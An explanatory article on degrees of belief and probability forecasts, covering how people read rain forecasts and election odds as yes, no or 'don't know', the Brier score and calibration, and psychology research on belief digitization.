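# Yes, No or a Probability: Why People Resist Degrees of Belief and How Forecasters Use Them

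## Three ways to answer a question about the future

A degree of belief, or credence, is a number that expresses how strongly a person believes a claim. It runs from 0, certainty that the claim is false, to 1, certainty that it is true, and people often give it as a percentage. Weather forecasters publish such numbers every day. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes tournaments held between 2011 and 2015, funded by the research wing of the US intelligence community, in which thousands of volunteers assigned probabilities to more than 500 world events.

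In ordinary conversation, people tend to answer a question about an uncertain event with "yes," "no" or "nobody can know." In this binary view, an uncertain claim can only be true, false or unanswerable.

Forecasters give probabilities in answer to both "Will it rain here tomorrow?" and "Will these two countries sign a ceasefire by 31 December?" Weather stations have records of many past days that resemble tomorrow. The ceasefire, however, concerns one particular war and one deadline, and people have long disputed whether such a one-off event can have a probability at all.

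### What each answer commits the speaker to

Both questions first need precise terms. The US National Weather Service's *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?* defines a percentage chance of rain as the chance that a given spot will receive at least 0.01 inch of water during a stated period of one to twelve hours. The percentage doesn't measure how much of the region gets wet, how long the rain lasts or how hard it falls. The rain question therefore has to specify a place for "here" and a period of hours for "tomorrow". The word "sign" and the date make the ceasefire question precise, so if the two governments announce a truce in December and sign the document on 2 January, the answer is no. Questions in the intelligence tournaments were written this way, including one from September 2011, "Who will be inaugurated as President of Russia in 2012?"

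A person who answers "yes" or "no" to the rain question makes a flat claim about tomorrow, which will turn out right or wrong by tomorrow night. A listener can't tell from either answer how sure the speaker was. In *The relationship between belief and credence* (2020), the philosopher Elizabeth Jackson says she believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, but her credence is about 0.9999 in the sum and only about 0.9 in the sunshine. A "yes" could express either belief. Philosophers who work without credences use three attitudes (believing a claim, disbelieving it, or withholding belief), which correspond fairly well to the everyday answers.

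Taken literally, "Nobody can know" is a claim about what people can know today, and it commits the speaker to very little about the weather. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 30% can agree with it completely. The speaker still has to decide whether to take an umbrella, and the answer doesn't help with that.

"30%" is a more demanding answer because it commits the speaker to a 70% chance of a dry day, since the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lays out an analysis in which a person's degree of belief is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. For small sums, 30% means that 30 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains.

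The same device shows why the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%. Suppose someone gives the ceasefire a 30% chance of being signed and an 80% chance of not being signed. They should be willing to pay 30 cents for a ticket on the signing and 80 cents for a ticket on no signing. If they buy both, they spend $1.10 and get back exactly $1, whatever the two governments do.

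A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain has not said "no", so rain would not by itself make the forecast wrong. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter contrasts this with a forecast of temperature or wind speed, which anyone can check against an instrument. No instrument can measure the chance of rain, only whether it rained.

### One word, two meanings

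Someone who gives a 30% chance of rain might mean that rain fell on 30% of comparable days. That is probability as a frequency: the number of cases in which a thing happened, divided by the number of cases. Or they might mean that their own confidence in rain stands at 30%, which is probability as a degree of belief. The psychologist Clifford Konold (1983), in *Conceptions of probability*, puts the two next to each other. A man can have a certain confidence that he will live to 60, and the confidence may come from anywhere. He can also look up his chances of living to 60 in a life-expectancy table, and then the number comes from recorded deaths. (Konold's own interest was in people who hear any question about probability as a request for a yes or a no, a habit he named the outcome approach.)

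Each meaning has had defenders who thought it was the only proper one. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan wrote in 1847 that by degree of probability "we really mean, or ought to mean, degree of belief". John Venn, writing in 1876 about the proportions of male and female births, held that "probability is nothing but that proportion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes another concept, the support that evidence gives a claim regardless of what anyone believes, as when detectives ask how strongly the clues point to one suspect.

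Weather forecasts show how easily people confuse the meanings of a probability. The historian of science Lorraine Daston (2007), in *The History of Emergences*, lists four things that "a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow" might mean: that the meteorologists are 70% certain of rain, that rain fell on 70% of similar days in the past, that it will rain for 70% of the period, or that 70% of well-informed meteorologists expect rain. Daston thought the second came closest to the official meaning, but the National Weather Service lists something very like it as a misreading, along with the third. A forecaster may well consult past days with the same weather pattern, but the published figure is the chance of rain tomorrow, not the share of those days when it rained.

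The best-known explanation of how one word came to have both meanings is in the philosopher Ian Hacking's *The Emergence of Probability* (1975). In Hacking's account, a "probable" opinion in the Renaissance was one that an authority or a respected judge had approved. Whether it was probable did not depend on evidence in the modern sense. People reached knowledge separately, by demonstration, and no amount of approval could turn an opinion into knowledge.

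The change came from what Hacking calls the low sciences, such as medicine and alchemy, whose practitioners could not demonstrate their conclusions and worked from signs instead. They thought of reading a sign as taking testimony from nature. A red sky in the morning would make a storm "probable" in the old sense, because nature, the best possible witness, had vouched for it. But some signs were more reliable than others, and people could tell which by seeing how often storms followed. "Probable" therefore came to involve frequency as well as approval. Daston points out that sailors had been reading the sky long before this. Hacking's 17th-century date was for the concept that one thing can be evidence for another and can justify more or less confidence in it.

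Hacking's chapter *Duality* (2006) dates the birth of probability to the decade around 1660, when its two meanings, frequency and degree of belief, appeared almost at once. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt published the first extensive statistical inferences from records of deaths, which dealt with frequencies. In 1665 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, then a young law student, proposed measuring degrees of proof in legal cases on a scale from 0 to 1, which is much closer to degrees of belief. The *Port Royal Logic*, a French textbook of 1662, was the first book to mention numerical measurement of something called "probability".

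Daniel Garber and Sandy Zabell disputed the dating because they found the supposedly new concept of evidence in ancient works on rhetoric and divination, and Hacking later acknowledged the force of their objection. The double meaning itself is not in doubt. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed calling the two concepts probability₁ and probability₂, but hardly anyone adopted the labels.

### A coin in the air and a coin under a hand

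A related distinction is between uncertainty about an event that has not happened yet and uncertainty about one that has happened but whose result is unknown to us. Spiegelhalter demonstrates this with a coin. Before tossing it, he asks for the probability of heads, and people cheerfully reply "50–50". He then tosses the coin, looks at it, covers it and asks, "What's your probability it's heads now?" Most people hesitate before grudgingly repeating "50–50".

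Before the toss, the uncertainty is aleatory, meaning that people attribute it to chance in the process. Once the coin is under the hand, the outcome is fixed and the remaining uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that people attribute it to their own lack of knowledge about something they could know. The observer's probability of heads is 50% both times, because nothing the observer has learned favours either side. Spiegelhalter has peeked, so his probability is 0% or 100%. He asks for "your" probability rather than "the" probability because two people looking at the same hand can hold different probabilities without either having reasoned badly.

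The hesitation suggests that people find it natural to give a probability for a future event but slightly improper to give one for a hidden fact. Yet even the first "50–50" depended on what the audience knew, or thought it knew. Spiegelhalter sometimes uses a two-headed coin to show that people's first answer rested on their trust in him.

Real questions usually involve both kinds of uncertainty. The two governments may have secretly agreed on terms last week, in which case part of the ceasefire question is already settled, but the forecaster doesn't know it. Other parts, such as whether a stray missile wrecks the talks in November, are still undecided as far as anyone can tell. A forecaster's 30% has to cover both. The forecaster can give that number without deciding whether the world is deterministic, a question Spiegelhalter leaves aside.

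### Terms for reading a forecaster's record

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. If it rained on tomorrow's date in 9 of the last 30 years, the base rate is 30%. The set of comparable cases is called the reference class, and someone has to choose it. For the ceasefire, it might contain all wars between two states, only wars that have lasted this long, or only wars in which talks have begun, and each choice may well give a different base rate. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with its author's chance of living to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and each description puts him in a class with its own survival rate.

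Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequencies of events. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they put at 30% happen about 30% of the time, those they put at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and so on. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single outcome is not enough to judge it.

The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if the day stays dry and 0.49 if it rains, while a flat "no", treated as 0%, scores 0 if it stays dry and 1 if it rains. Always saying 50% scores 0.25. The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, whose 1950 paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared gaps for "rain"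 and "no rain". With two possible outcomes, that version gives double the figures here and runs from 0 to 2. The organisers of the intelligence tournaments also used the doubled version, so it matters which one a published score uses.

### Unknown outcome, unknown probability, no opinion

"Nobody can know whether they will sign" can express several states of mind, and people slide between them without noticing.

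The speaker may mean only that the outcome is unknown. An urn might hold ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the other sixty blue or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Before a blind draw, no one knows whether the marble will be red, but the probability of red is one in three. People normally use a probability because they don't know the outcome.

A bet on blue is different because the urn may hold anywhere from zero to sixty blue marbles, so the chance of drawing one lies somewhere between zero and two in three. Here the probability is unknown as well as the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls the bet on red risky and the bet on blue ambiguous. Someone who says that nobody can know about the ceasefire may have this ambiguity in mind, because no urn, table or long run of identical wars fixes its probability.

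Such a person may still have a degree of belief. Someone betting on the urn might treat blue and yellow as equally likely and put blue at one in three, the same as red, but with much less information behind the number. Philosophers call the amount of information behind a probability its weight of evidence. Others would give a range or decline to give a number, and people still disagree about which of these responses is reasonable. But all of them have considered the bet, and none would put blue at 90%.

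Having no opinion is different from suspending judgment. In *Suspended Judgment* (2013), the philosopher Jane Friedman asks whether Charles de Gaulle took a walk along the Seine on 24 July 1967. Until they meet the question, most readers neither believe that he did nor believe that he did not, and they have not suspended judgment either. On Friedman's account, even thinking about the question is not enough. A reader who starts to puzzle over it, goes off to deal with the plumber and forgets it has not become an agnostic about de Gaulle's walk. Suspending judgment means taking up an attitude of indecision. *Suspending is believing* (2021) differs from Friedman in treating that attitude as a kind of belief, but agrees that an agnostic has a neutral opinion rather than no opinion.

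The distinction matters for the ceasefire because "nobody can know" is often a considered view, even though it sounds like having no view. Friedman adds that a person who suspends judgment may still favour one side. They may think the ceasefire is more likely to fail without having decided that it will. They can sincerely say that nobody can know and still think 60 cents is far too much to pay for a ticket worth a dollar if the two countries sign.

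## Hearing a probability as yes, no or "don't know"

Some people hear "yes," "no" or "I don't know" even when a speaker gives them a probability. Konold's outcome approach describes how they do this. Konold had taught probability to psychology students and wanted to understand the ideas they brought to class. Sixteen undergraduates at the University of Massachusetts each spent about an hour thinking aloud while they worked on problems about uncertain events. Konold described the interviews in a 1983 dissertation and a later paper, *Informal conceptions of probability* (1989).

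### From "how likely?" to "will it?"

The first question in one of the problems was what it means when a weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. The forecast is about how likely rain is, but a listener who takes the outcome approach starts by asking instead whether it will rain.

The listener then uses the percentage to pick an answer. 100% means yes, 0% means no and 50% means "I don't know." The listener treats any other number as whichever of the three seems closest, perhaps with some allowance for error, and marks the forecast right or wrong when the day is over.

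Several students took a 70% forecast as a yes, even though 70 is closer to 50 than to 100. One said, "I take that as fact." Another compared 70 to a grade of C and called it "close to 100". A third worked out that 75 is halfway between 50 and 100, noticed that 70 is almost 75, and decided that there was a pretty good chance of rain.

Students who thought this way had little respect for a forecast of 50%. One said that anyone could come up with it by looking at the sky. Another thought that a forecaster who said 50/50 "didn't really know what he was talking about". But in a place where it rains one day in ten, a 50% forecast is a serious warning, since it means rain is five times as likely as usual.

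In *Superforecasting*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner compare this kind of thinking to a mental dial with only three settings: yes, no and maybe.

Turning a 70% chance of rain into "take an umbrella" is not a mistake in itself, because people have to either take one or leave it at home. Someone who understands the forecast may make the same choice but still expects about three in ten such days to stay dry. (In a related habit, which psychologists call belief digitization, people admit that the less likely outcome is possible but then reason as if it were not.) Konold asked the students about the dry days to find out what they expected.

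### A dry day after a 70% forecast

When asked about a forecaster who gave a 70% chance of rain on a day when it didn't rain, six of the 16 students concluded that the forecast had been incorrect. One said, "He's inaccurate, but everyone's entitled to a mistake." Two students suggested that the forecast had been correct when it was made, but that the weather had changed since. This explanation excuses the forecaster, but it still assumes that a correct 70% forecast rules out a dry day.

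Konold then described ten days, each with a 70% forecast of rain, and said it had rained on seven of them. Three students saw that this matched the forecasts perfectly. Nine called the forecaster only "pretty accurate" or something similar, and one of them praised a record of "only three misses out of ten days". Konold asked eight of these nine what the forecaster should have predicted on the dry days. All eight wanted a number lower than 70%, and most wanted one below 50%.

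The eight had a point, because a forecaster who could have picked out the three dry days in advance would have been more useful. But if a forecaster says 70% ten times, seven wet days is the best possible fit. The students who counted misses were marking each day's forecast right or wrong, so only ten wet days would have earned full marks. One student who was torn between the two views said that the forecasters "didn't predict a ten-day span; they predicted each individual day". That is true, but one day's weather can't show whether 70% was a good number.

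### A bone, a painted die and the search for causes

Konold also noticed that students who thought this way tended to look for causes. Three took the 70% as a measurement of whatever produces rain, such as cloud or moisture, and one wondered if it meant 70% humidity. On this view, a dry day is a sign that someone misread the instruments or that the clouds moved.

The tendency was easier to see when Konold gave the students a bone with six sides labelled A to F and asked which side was most likely to land facing up. Two students said they couldn't tell without rolling it. The rest inspected it and made a prediction. After a single roll, nine students called their prediction right or wrong, although two of them added that a prediction could fail on one roll and still be sound.

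The obvious way to learn more about the bone is to keep rolling it. Most students used their rolls to revise their predictions, but five doubted that more rolls would help. Konold then showed everyone the results of 1,000 rolls, in which D had come up 375 times, B 279, C 244, E 52, A 50 and F never. Three students ignored these figures when they predicted the next ten rolls. One of them agreed from the list that D had come up most often, inspected the bone again and said, "I still think C."

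Konold's explanation is that these students saw the counts as a by-product. How the bone lands depends on its shape and the way a person throws it, and earlier results don't affect it. Someone predicting the next roll may therefore trust a careful look at the bone more than a list of results, especially when the results seem to vary between sets of rolls.

Twelve of the students came back for a second interview, which let Konold test the idea on new problems. In one, a die has five black sides and one white side, and someone rolls it six times. The students had to say which was more likely, five blacks and one white or six blacks. The answer, given in *Inconsistencies in Students' Reasoning about Probability* (Konold, Pollatsek and colleagues, 1993), is five blacks and one white. The white side can turn up on any of the six rolls, so the chance of that result is 6 × (5/6)⁵ × (1/6), or about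 0.402. The chance of six blacks is (5/6)⁶, or about 0.335.

Seven of the 12 chose six blacks. One explained that each roll is separate and that the dominant colour will come up each time. If the task is to call each roll, black is the best call every time, which gives six blacks. The error is useful evidence because the students likely to make it were those who had leaned towards the outcome approach in the first interviews. It is also evidence against the rival explanation that people judge a result by how closely it resembles its source. Five blacks and one white matches the die's faces exactly, so people who judged by resemblance would have chosen the right answer.

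Konold did not think these students were confused. If the aim is to predict the next result, it makes sense to look for causes, settle on yes or no and count the correct predictions. Many everyday decisions also work like this. A juror has to vote guilty or not guilty in a case that will never come up again, and people deciding whether to marry rarely have frequencies to consult or much use for them. People who look for causes may also find one they can control. Konold conceded that frequencies would help with other decisions, such as which car to buy. Someone who hears both 70% and 95% as "yes" also can't tell when it is worth preparing for a "no".

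Sixteen students are too few to show how common any of this is, and all of them volunteered on a sign-up sheet in one university's psychology building. Konold did every interview and built the outcome approach from the transcripts, so the only independent check on it was the second round, which used the same students. Only a few students followed the approach consistently. Most mixed it with ideas from statistics, and the 1989 paper presents it as an account of how some of the 16 reasoned.

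A larger study in the 1993 paper suggests that the same person can use the approach on one question and not on the next. Konold and colleagues gave students four sequences of five coin flips, such as THHTH and THTTT, and asked which was most likely. Of the 86 who answered, 72% correctly said that all four were equally likely. The researchers then asked, on the same page, which sequence was least likely, and only 38% of the answers were "equally likely". About half of the students who had answered the first question correctly chose one sequence as the least likely.

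The likely reason is that some students took the first question as a request to predict the actual flips. In an earlier trial of the question, many students had explained the correct answer by writing that nobody could predict which sequence would come up. They used "equally likely" to mean "any of these could happen". This amounts to saying "I don't know" in words that sound like a probability, and a teacher marking the test would have given it full credit.

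### When "50" means "don't know"

People use the number 50 in the same way in surveys, which have much larger samples. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, looked at surveys that asked people for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. Suspiciously many people answered 50, which would be an extremely high estimate for such an event.

Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin concluded that some people who answered 50% were thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty" and meant that they had no idea. The surveys had asked people to come up with a number themselves. When the researchers instead offered a scale with the possible answers marked on it, the spike at 50 disappeared. People who really believed the chance was 50% should have chosen 50 in both formats.

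Such answers can badly distort a survey's average. Suppose that 80 people out of 100 put their chance of some illness at 5%, and the other 20 write "50" because they don't know. The average is 14%, and a researcher might conclude that the public greatly exaggerates the danger, even though most people gave a low number and the rest didn't mean "50" as an estimate.

Later researchers asked people directly what they had meant. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, had 1,020 people judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then say whether each number was a good estimate or meant that they did not know the chances. People were more likely to say they did not know when they had answered 50 than when they had given any other number. Using 50 this way was more common among people with less education and those with less skill with numbers. The answers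 that people explained as "don't know" were less closely related to their age and illnesses than other answers were, so people seem to have been truthful when they said they did not know.

The US Health and Retirement Study adopted a similar follow-up question in 2008. People who gave a 50% chance that shares would rise had to say whether they thought a rise and a fall about equally likely or were just unsure. In *What can we learn from the fifties?*, Gouret (2015) found a way to sort the answers in an older US survey that had no such question. Respondents had named the lowest and highest amounts a $1,000 investment might be worth in a year, then given the probability that it would exceed various sums. Gouret counted a probability as uninformative if it clashed badly with the person's own range.

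By that test, at least 65% of the 50s were uninformative. But 50s made up no more than 70% of the uninformative answers, and most of the others were multiples of five or ten. Deleting every 50 would therefore remove some real estimates and leave many uninformative answers in the data.

The form of the question affects how often people answer "yes" or "no" as well as "don't know." Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, asked a representative sample of Dutch people about their chances of dying, catching flu and so on. Some gave a number, while others marked a line from 0% to 100%. Those who marked the line gave fewer answers of 0%, 50% and 100%, and the difference was largest among people who were less comfortable with numbers. The Dutch respondents were stating their own probabilities, whereas Konold's students were interpreting a forecaster's. Still, the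 result suggests that some people who answer "yes," "no" or "don't know" have finer opinions and will express them if they can see the numbers in between.

### Thirty percent of what?

People can also misunderstand a forecast because they don't know what the percentage refers to. In 1980 the meteorologist Allan Murphy and colleagues asked 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, about a 30% chance of precipitation. Most misunderstood the forecast, but Murphy's group concluded that they were confused about the event being forecast and had no particular trouble with probabilities.

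In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in public places in five cities what such a forecast means. Participants chose among three readings: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the days reading. Only a fifth to a third of people did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, where the most popular answer was 30% of the time. People in these four cities most often picked the days reading as the worst of the three, and one person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd".

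Gigerenzer and colleagues counted the answer about days as correct because meteorologists check their forecasts that way. But none of the three options was "a 30% chance that it will rain here". When people could use their own words, they often said something close to that, such as "a 3 in 10 chance of raining tomorrow". The survey is therefore better evidence of which paraphrase people prefer than of how many misunderstand the forecast.

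The same confusion can arise wherever someone gives a percentage without saying what it is a percentage of. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took Prozac, an antidepressant. The psychiatrist meant that three to five in ten patients would have a problem. Many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

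A Berliner who takes a 30% chance of rain to mean rain for 30% of the day understands the number but applies it to the wrong thing. Most of Konold's students knew that the forecast was about whether it would rain tomorrow, but they misunderstood the number. These are separate confusions, since one of the 16 students had the first without the second. This student wrongly believed that a 70% forecast meant rain over 70% of the area, but also said that a forecaster with seven wet days out of ten was "exactly right".

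Both mistakes can nevertheless lead people to hear a forecast as a "yes". Someone who expects rain for 30% of the time, or in 30% of the region, is sure that it will rain somewhere. This doesn't seem to make much difference to when people take an umbrella. People who chose the days said they would take one at a 56% chance of rain on average, compared with 54% for those who chose the time and 51% for those who chose the region.

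Sometimes the public doesn't see the number. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that journalists turn forecasters' percentages into "it will rain" or "it will not rain".

### When the favourite loses

The best-known recent case of a forecast favouring an outcome that didn't happen is the 2016 US presidential election. According to the media-criticism site iMediaEthics, FiveThirtyEight's final forecast gave Hillary Clinton a 71.4% chance of winning, and the *New York Times*'s gave her 85%. Clinton lost, and many people accused the forecasters of getting it wrong. Six of the students had judged the forecaster the same way in Konold's question about rain, where the probability was almost the same as FiveThirtyEight's.

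Some of the criticism had a better basis. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, point out that many forecasters put Clinton's chance of winning above 90%, and blame this on a failure to allow for all the errors in polls, including those that many polls share. This criticism is of the forecasters' methods, so it would have been just as fair if Clinton had won.

To see how people read such forecasts, Westwood and colleagues showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an imaginary Senate race. Some saw the candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw the probability of winning, and some saw both. The two figures can differ widely even when they come from the same polls, because a small lead makes victory very likely if the polls measure it precisely. In this experiment, 55% of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning.

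On average, people who saw the 55% expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while people who saw the 87% expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide. Across the experiment, people who saw a probability were also more certain about who would win. Both results suggest that people hear a high probability as a safe "yes".

But when the researchers asked the same people how likely the candidate was to win, the average answer was about 70%, well below the 87% they had just read, so they had not simply rounded that figure up to 100%. Part of the explanation may be that people confused vote share with the chance of winning, since 38% of all participants gave the same number for both. Among those who saw only a probability, about 9% gave that number as the vote share. This confusion looks more like the one over hours of rain than like the outcome approach, and it could account for some of the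 imagined landslide.

*In Dice We Trust* (Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, 2024) tested how learning the result affects people's trust in a forecast. In three experiments, 498 people each followed ten simulated presidential elections. For each one, they saw a forecast, learned who had won, rated their trust in the forecast and chose which of several forecasting websites to use next time. The less likely candidate won two of the ten elections.

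The favourites' chances ranged from 56% to 95%, and the underdogs' chances add up to about 2.5 expected upsets in ten elections, so two upsets were no reason to think badly of the forecasts. Even so, participants trusted a website more after its favourite had won and were more likely to choose it again. For one of the displays, a win by the favourite raised the probability of choosing it by about 14 percentage points, though the true effect could plausibly be from 3 to 24. Participants also tended to trust a forecast more if it favoured their own candidate.

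Participants had some reason to care about single results, because they won or lost money depending on whether their candidate was elected. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this rewarded participants for picking winners, even though a "wrong" forecast can be as good as a "correct" one. The researchers also tried to limit the loss of trust after an upset by showing the result against the full range of outcomes the forecast had allowed for. On average this made little or no difference, and sometimes it lowered people's ratings, perhaps because it reminded them of the "mistake".

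## Reasoning onward as if the likeliest answer were true

People can understand a 70% forecast of rain and still use it wrongly. They may say that rain is likely but a dry day is possible, then answer as though rain were certain when asked whether the roads will be slippery. This error is called belief digitization. Unlike the outcome approach, it also affects probabilities that people have worked out for themselves.

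### The possibility that drops out

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient's rash has a 70% chance of coming from cause A and a 30% chance of coming from cause B. Fever follows A in 10% of cases and B in 90%. To find the chance of a fever, the doctor can use the law of total probability, which means multiplying the probability of each cause by the chance of fever with that cause, then adding the results:

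P(fever) = (0.7 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 0.9) = 0.07 + 0.27 = 0.34

Out of 100 such patients, 70 have A and 7 of them develop a fever, while 30 have B and 27 of them do. The correct prediction for fever is therefore 34%, and most of the fevers come from B, the less likely cause. A doctor who treats A as certain predicts 10%.

The error equals the probability of the ignored cause multiplied by the difference that cause would make, here 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 percentage points. If fever followed B in only 12% of cases, the right answer would be 10.6%, and the doctor could ignore B without much harm. The shortcut does the most harm when the less likely cause has very different consequences.

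### Snails in a lake

Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020), in *Belief digitization*, tested for this habit in eight studies. Participants learned about two hypotheses that fitted the same information, one more plausible than the other. They acknowledged that the less plausible hypothesis might be true but ignored it when making predictions. This happened whether the more plausible hypothesis was simpler, fitted the evidence better or had a higher stated probability.

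The same psychologists had described some of these results in *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (2015). In one problem, a lake has lost its sculpin fish and crayfish. Juga snails cause both losses. Scuta snails cause only the loss of fish and aspera snails only the loss of crayfish, so those two together would also explain both losses. Participants then read that the snails in each explanation "occasionally" or "usually" lead to a growth of bacteria, and estimated the probability that this lake had bacteria.

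The researchers changed "occasionally" to "usually" for each explanation separately. Someone who takes both explanations seriously should give a higher answer after either change. Among the 78 people who always preferred the simpler explanation, changing the word for that explanation raised the average answer from 51% to 72%. Changing the word for the more complicated explanation had no detectable effect (the average was 49%).

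The researchers checked whether these people thought the complicated explanation was too unlikely to matter. They asked another group to put a probability on each explanation first. Those who consistently rated the simpler explanation at least as likely as the complicated one gave the simpler one 66% on average and the complicated one 34%. When they made predictions about bacteria, they still ignored the 34% chance that the complicated explanation was true.

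In another version, participants read that the lake had a 65% chance of containing Juga snails and a 35% chance of containing Scuta snails, so they no longer had to infer a cause. They still ignored the less likely snail. But a different group of participants took the less likely snail into account when the researchers added that "occasionally" meant about 20% of the time and "usually" about 80%.

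| How often bacteria follow each snail | Average answer, words only | Average answer, with percentages | Correct answer for those percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both occasionally | 66% | 34% | 20% |
| Juga (65% likely) usually, Scuta occasionally | 71% | 65% | 59% |
| Juga occasionally, Scuta (35% likely) usually | 61% | 48% | 41% |

With percentages, the less likely snail raised the average by about 14 points, when the correct increase was 21. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people can treat the question as a maths problem when they have a full set of numbers. People know that the second possibility matters, but don't seem to think of it unless they have all the figures, which they rarely do outside a laboratory.

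The words-only version is weaker evidence than it looks. Even the likelier snail raised the average by only about five points, so the less likely one, given its proper weight, would have raised it by about three, which is hard to detect. The experiment with 78 people is more convincing because the favoured explanation moved their answers by 21 points. If they had divided their confidence about two to one, as the next group did, the other explanation should have moved the average by about 11 points.

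Johnson and colleagues built on a 1994 experiment in which the psychologists Murphy and Ross showed people drawings by several children. Three of the five triangles were by a child called Bob, and people thought a new triangle had about a 60% chance of being his, but they predicted its colour from Bob's drawings alone. The snail experiment suggests that people do the same with causes. The 1994 result might have applied only to sorting things into categories, since a drawing either is or isn't Bob's.

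### Money on the less likely policy

People might be more careful when thinking about money. In *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction*, Johnson and Hill (2017) asked online participants to predict the US stock market three months ahead. In one experiment, participants read that analysts gave a foreign government a 70% chance of increasing public spending and a 30% chance of cutting it. They also read whether each policy would make American shares likely or unlikely to rise.

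When neither policy favoured a rise, participants predicted an average gain of 0.33%. When the 70% policy favoured one, they predicted 3.57%. When only the 30% policy did, they predicted 0.37%, almost the same as if that policy had not existed. Johnson and Hill calculated from the participants' other answers that this last figure should have been 1.75%.

Some participants may have had a good reason to pay little attention to the 30%. They were asked to estimate the market's future value, and may have given the single most likely value instead of an average over both policies. Johnson and Hill reply that practically everyone would have had to read the question this way to produce the result. They had also run an experiment that asked for the probability of a rise, where this explanation doesn't apply. The less likely policy moved that answer only from 29% to 30%, when it should have been about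 38%.

Participants who reported more investing experience or knowledge did no better. But the participants were all members of the public answering questions online, and Johnson and Hill accept that professionals with money at stake might behave differently, or might correct prices by profiting from other people's mistakes. If enough traders did digitize, prices could swing too far. For example, news that lowers the chance of a policy from 70% to 30% justifies a 40-point change in belief, but a trader who rounds both figures goes from 100% to 0%.

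### Two tests that disagree

People also have to decide how far to trust their sources, often before they know which was right. Dewitt, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Categorical Belief Updating Under Uncertainty*, gave 225 people the early records of two cancer tests. In one version, a blood test had been right in six of its seven positive reports, and a scan had been right in four of its seven negative reports. The blood test then indicated that a new patient would develop cancer, and the scan indicated the opposite. Doctors might have to wait 20 years to find out which was correct.

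Participants had to say whether the disagreement should change their estimate of each test's accuracy for that kind of report. It should lower both estimates slightly. In the researchers' model, the patient has about a 61% chance of developing cancer once both results are in. The blood test's new report is therefore 61% likely to be right, well below its record of six out of seven. As a rough calculation, counting that report as 0.61 of a correct one changes the record to 6.61 out of 8, which lowers the test's estimated accuracy from 86% to 83%. The scan's report is only 39% likely to be right, so its estimated accuracy falls from 57% to 55%.

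Only six of the 225 participants lowered both estimates. A third raised their estimate for the test with the better record and lowered it for the other. That would be correct if they knew that the better test was right this time, and most of them said they had assumed it was. Another third changed neither estimate.

Dewitt and colleagues think both groups saw the same two options, updating as if they were certain or not updating at all. On average, both groups were about 75% sure that the better test was right. Those who changed nothing made no use of this fairly strong opinion. They said they would need to be 84% sure before raising the better test's score, compared with 76% for the others. Most of those who changed nothing also agreed that it was wrong to make any change until they knew the patient's true condition.

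Some of the 73 people who changed nothing may have had a better reason. The correct changes are only two or three points, and 14 of them said that one more patient would make a negligible difference. The problem is also hard enough that people could get it wrong without thinking digitally. The other group's answer is more worrying, because a test with a lucky early record would get the credit for every disagreement. That would improve its record and make it look even more trustworthy the next time. However, Dewitt and colleagues tested only one disagreement, and people might give the other test some credit after several.

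### When people keep several possibilities in mind

Danger seems to make people less likely to treat the likeliest answer as certain. Johnson and Hill cite a 2013 study by Zhu and Murphy in which people were more likely to consider several categories when those categories were threatening. A walker who thinks a shape in the grass is probably a stick may still step around it in case it is a snake.

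Researchers also disagree about how far the habit extends outside experiments. *Conviction Narrative Theory* (2022), which Johnson co-wrote, proposes more broadly that people facing deep uncertainty choose one story that explains their situation and project it into the future. A reply, *High-stakes decisions do not require narrative conviction but narrative flexibility* (2023), argues that people imagine several stories, keep them in mind throughout a decision, and benefit from this flexibility.

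People may also have doubts that they don't express as probabilities. In *Reasoning beyond clicks*, Knauff and Gazzo Castañeda (2025) asked people questions such as whether a phone rings when someone calls it, and let them answer in their own words. In the first of two small experiments, with 20 participants, about 30% of the answers expressed no doubt, 42% mentioned an exception, and 29% used words such as "probably" or "usually". The second experiment, with 37 participants, had similar results.

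Knauff and Gazzo Castañeda take this as evidence that rating scales make people look more probabilistic than they are. But roughly 70% of the answers expressed some doubt. Someone who says "not if the battery is dead" is considering a second possibility without giving it a number. The researchers also counted a bare "yes" as certain, though the person may have had exceptions in mind that didn't seem worth mentioning.

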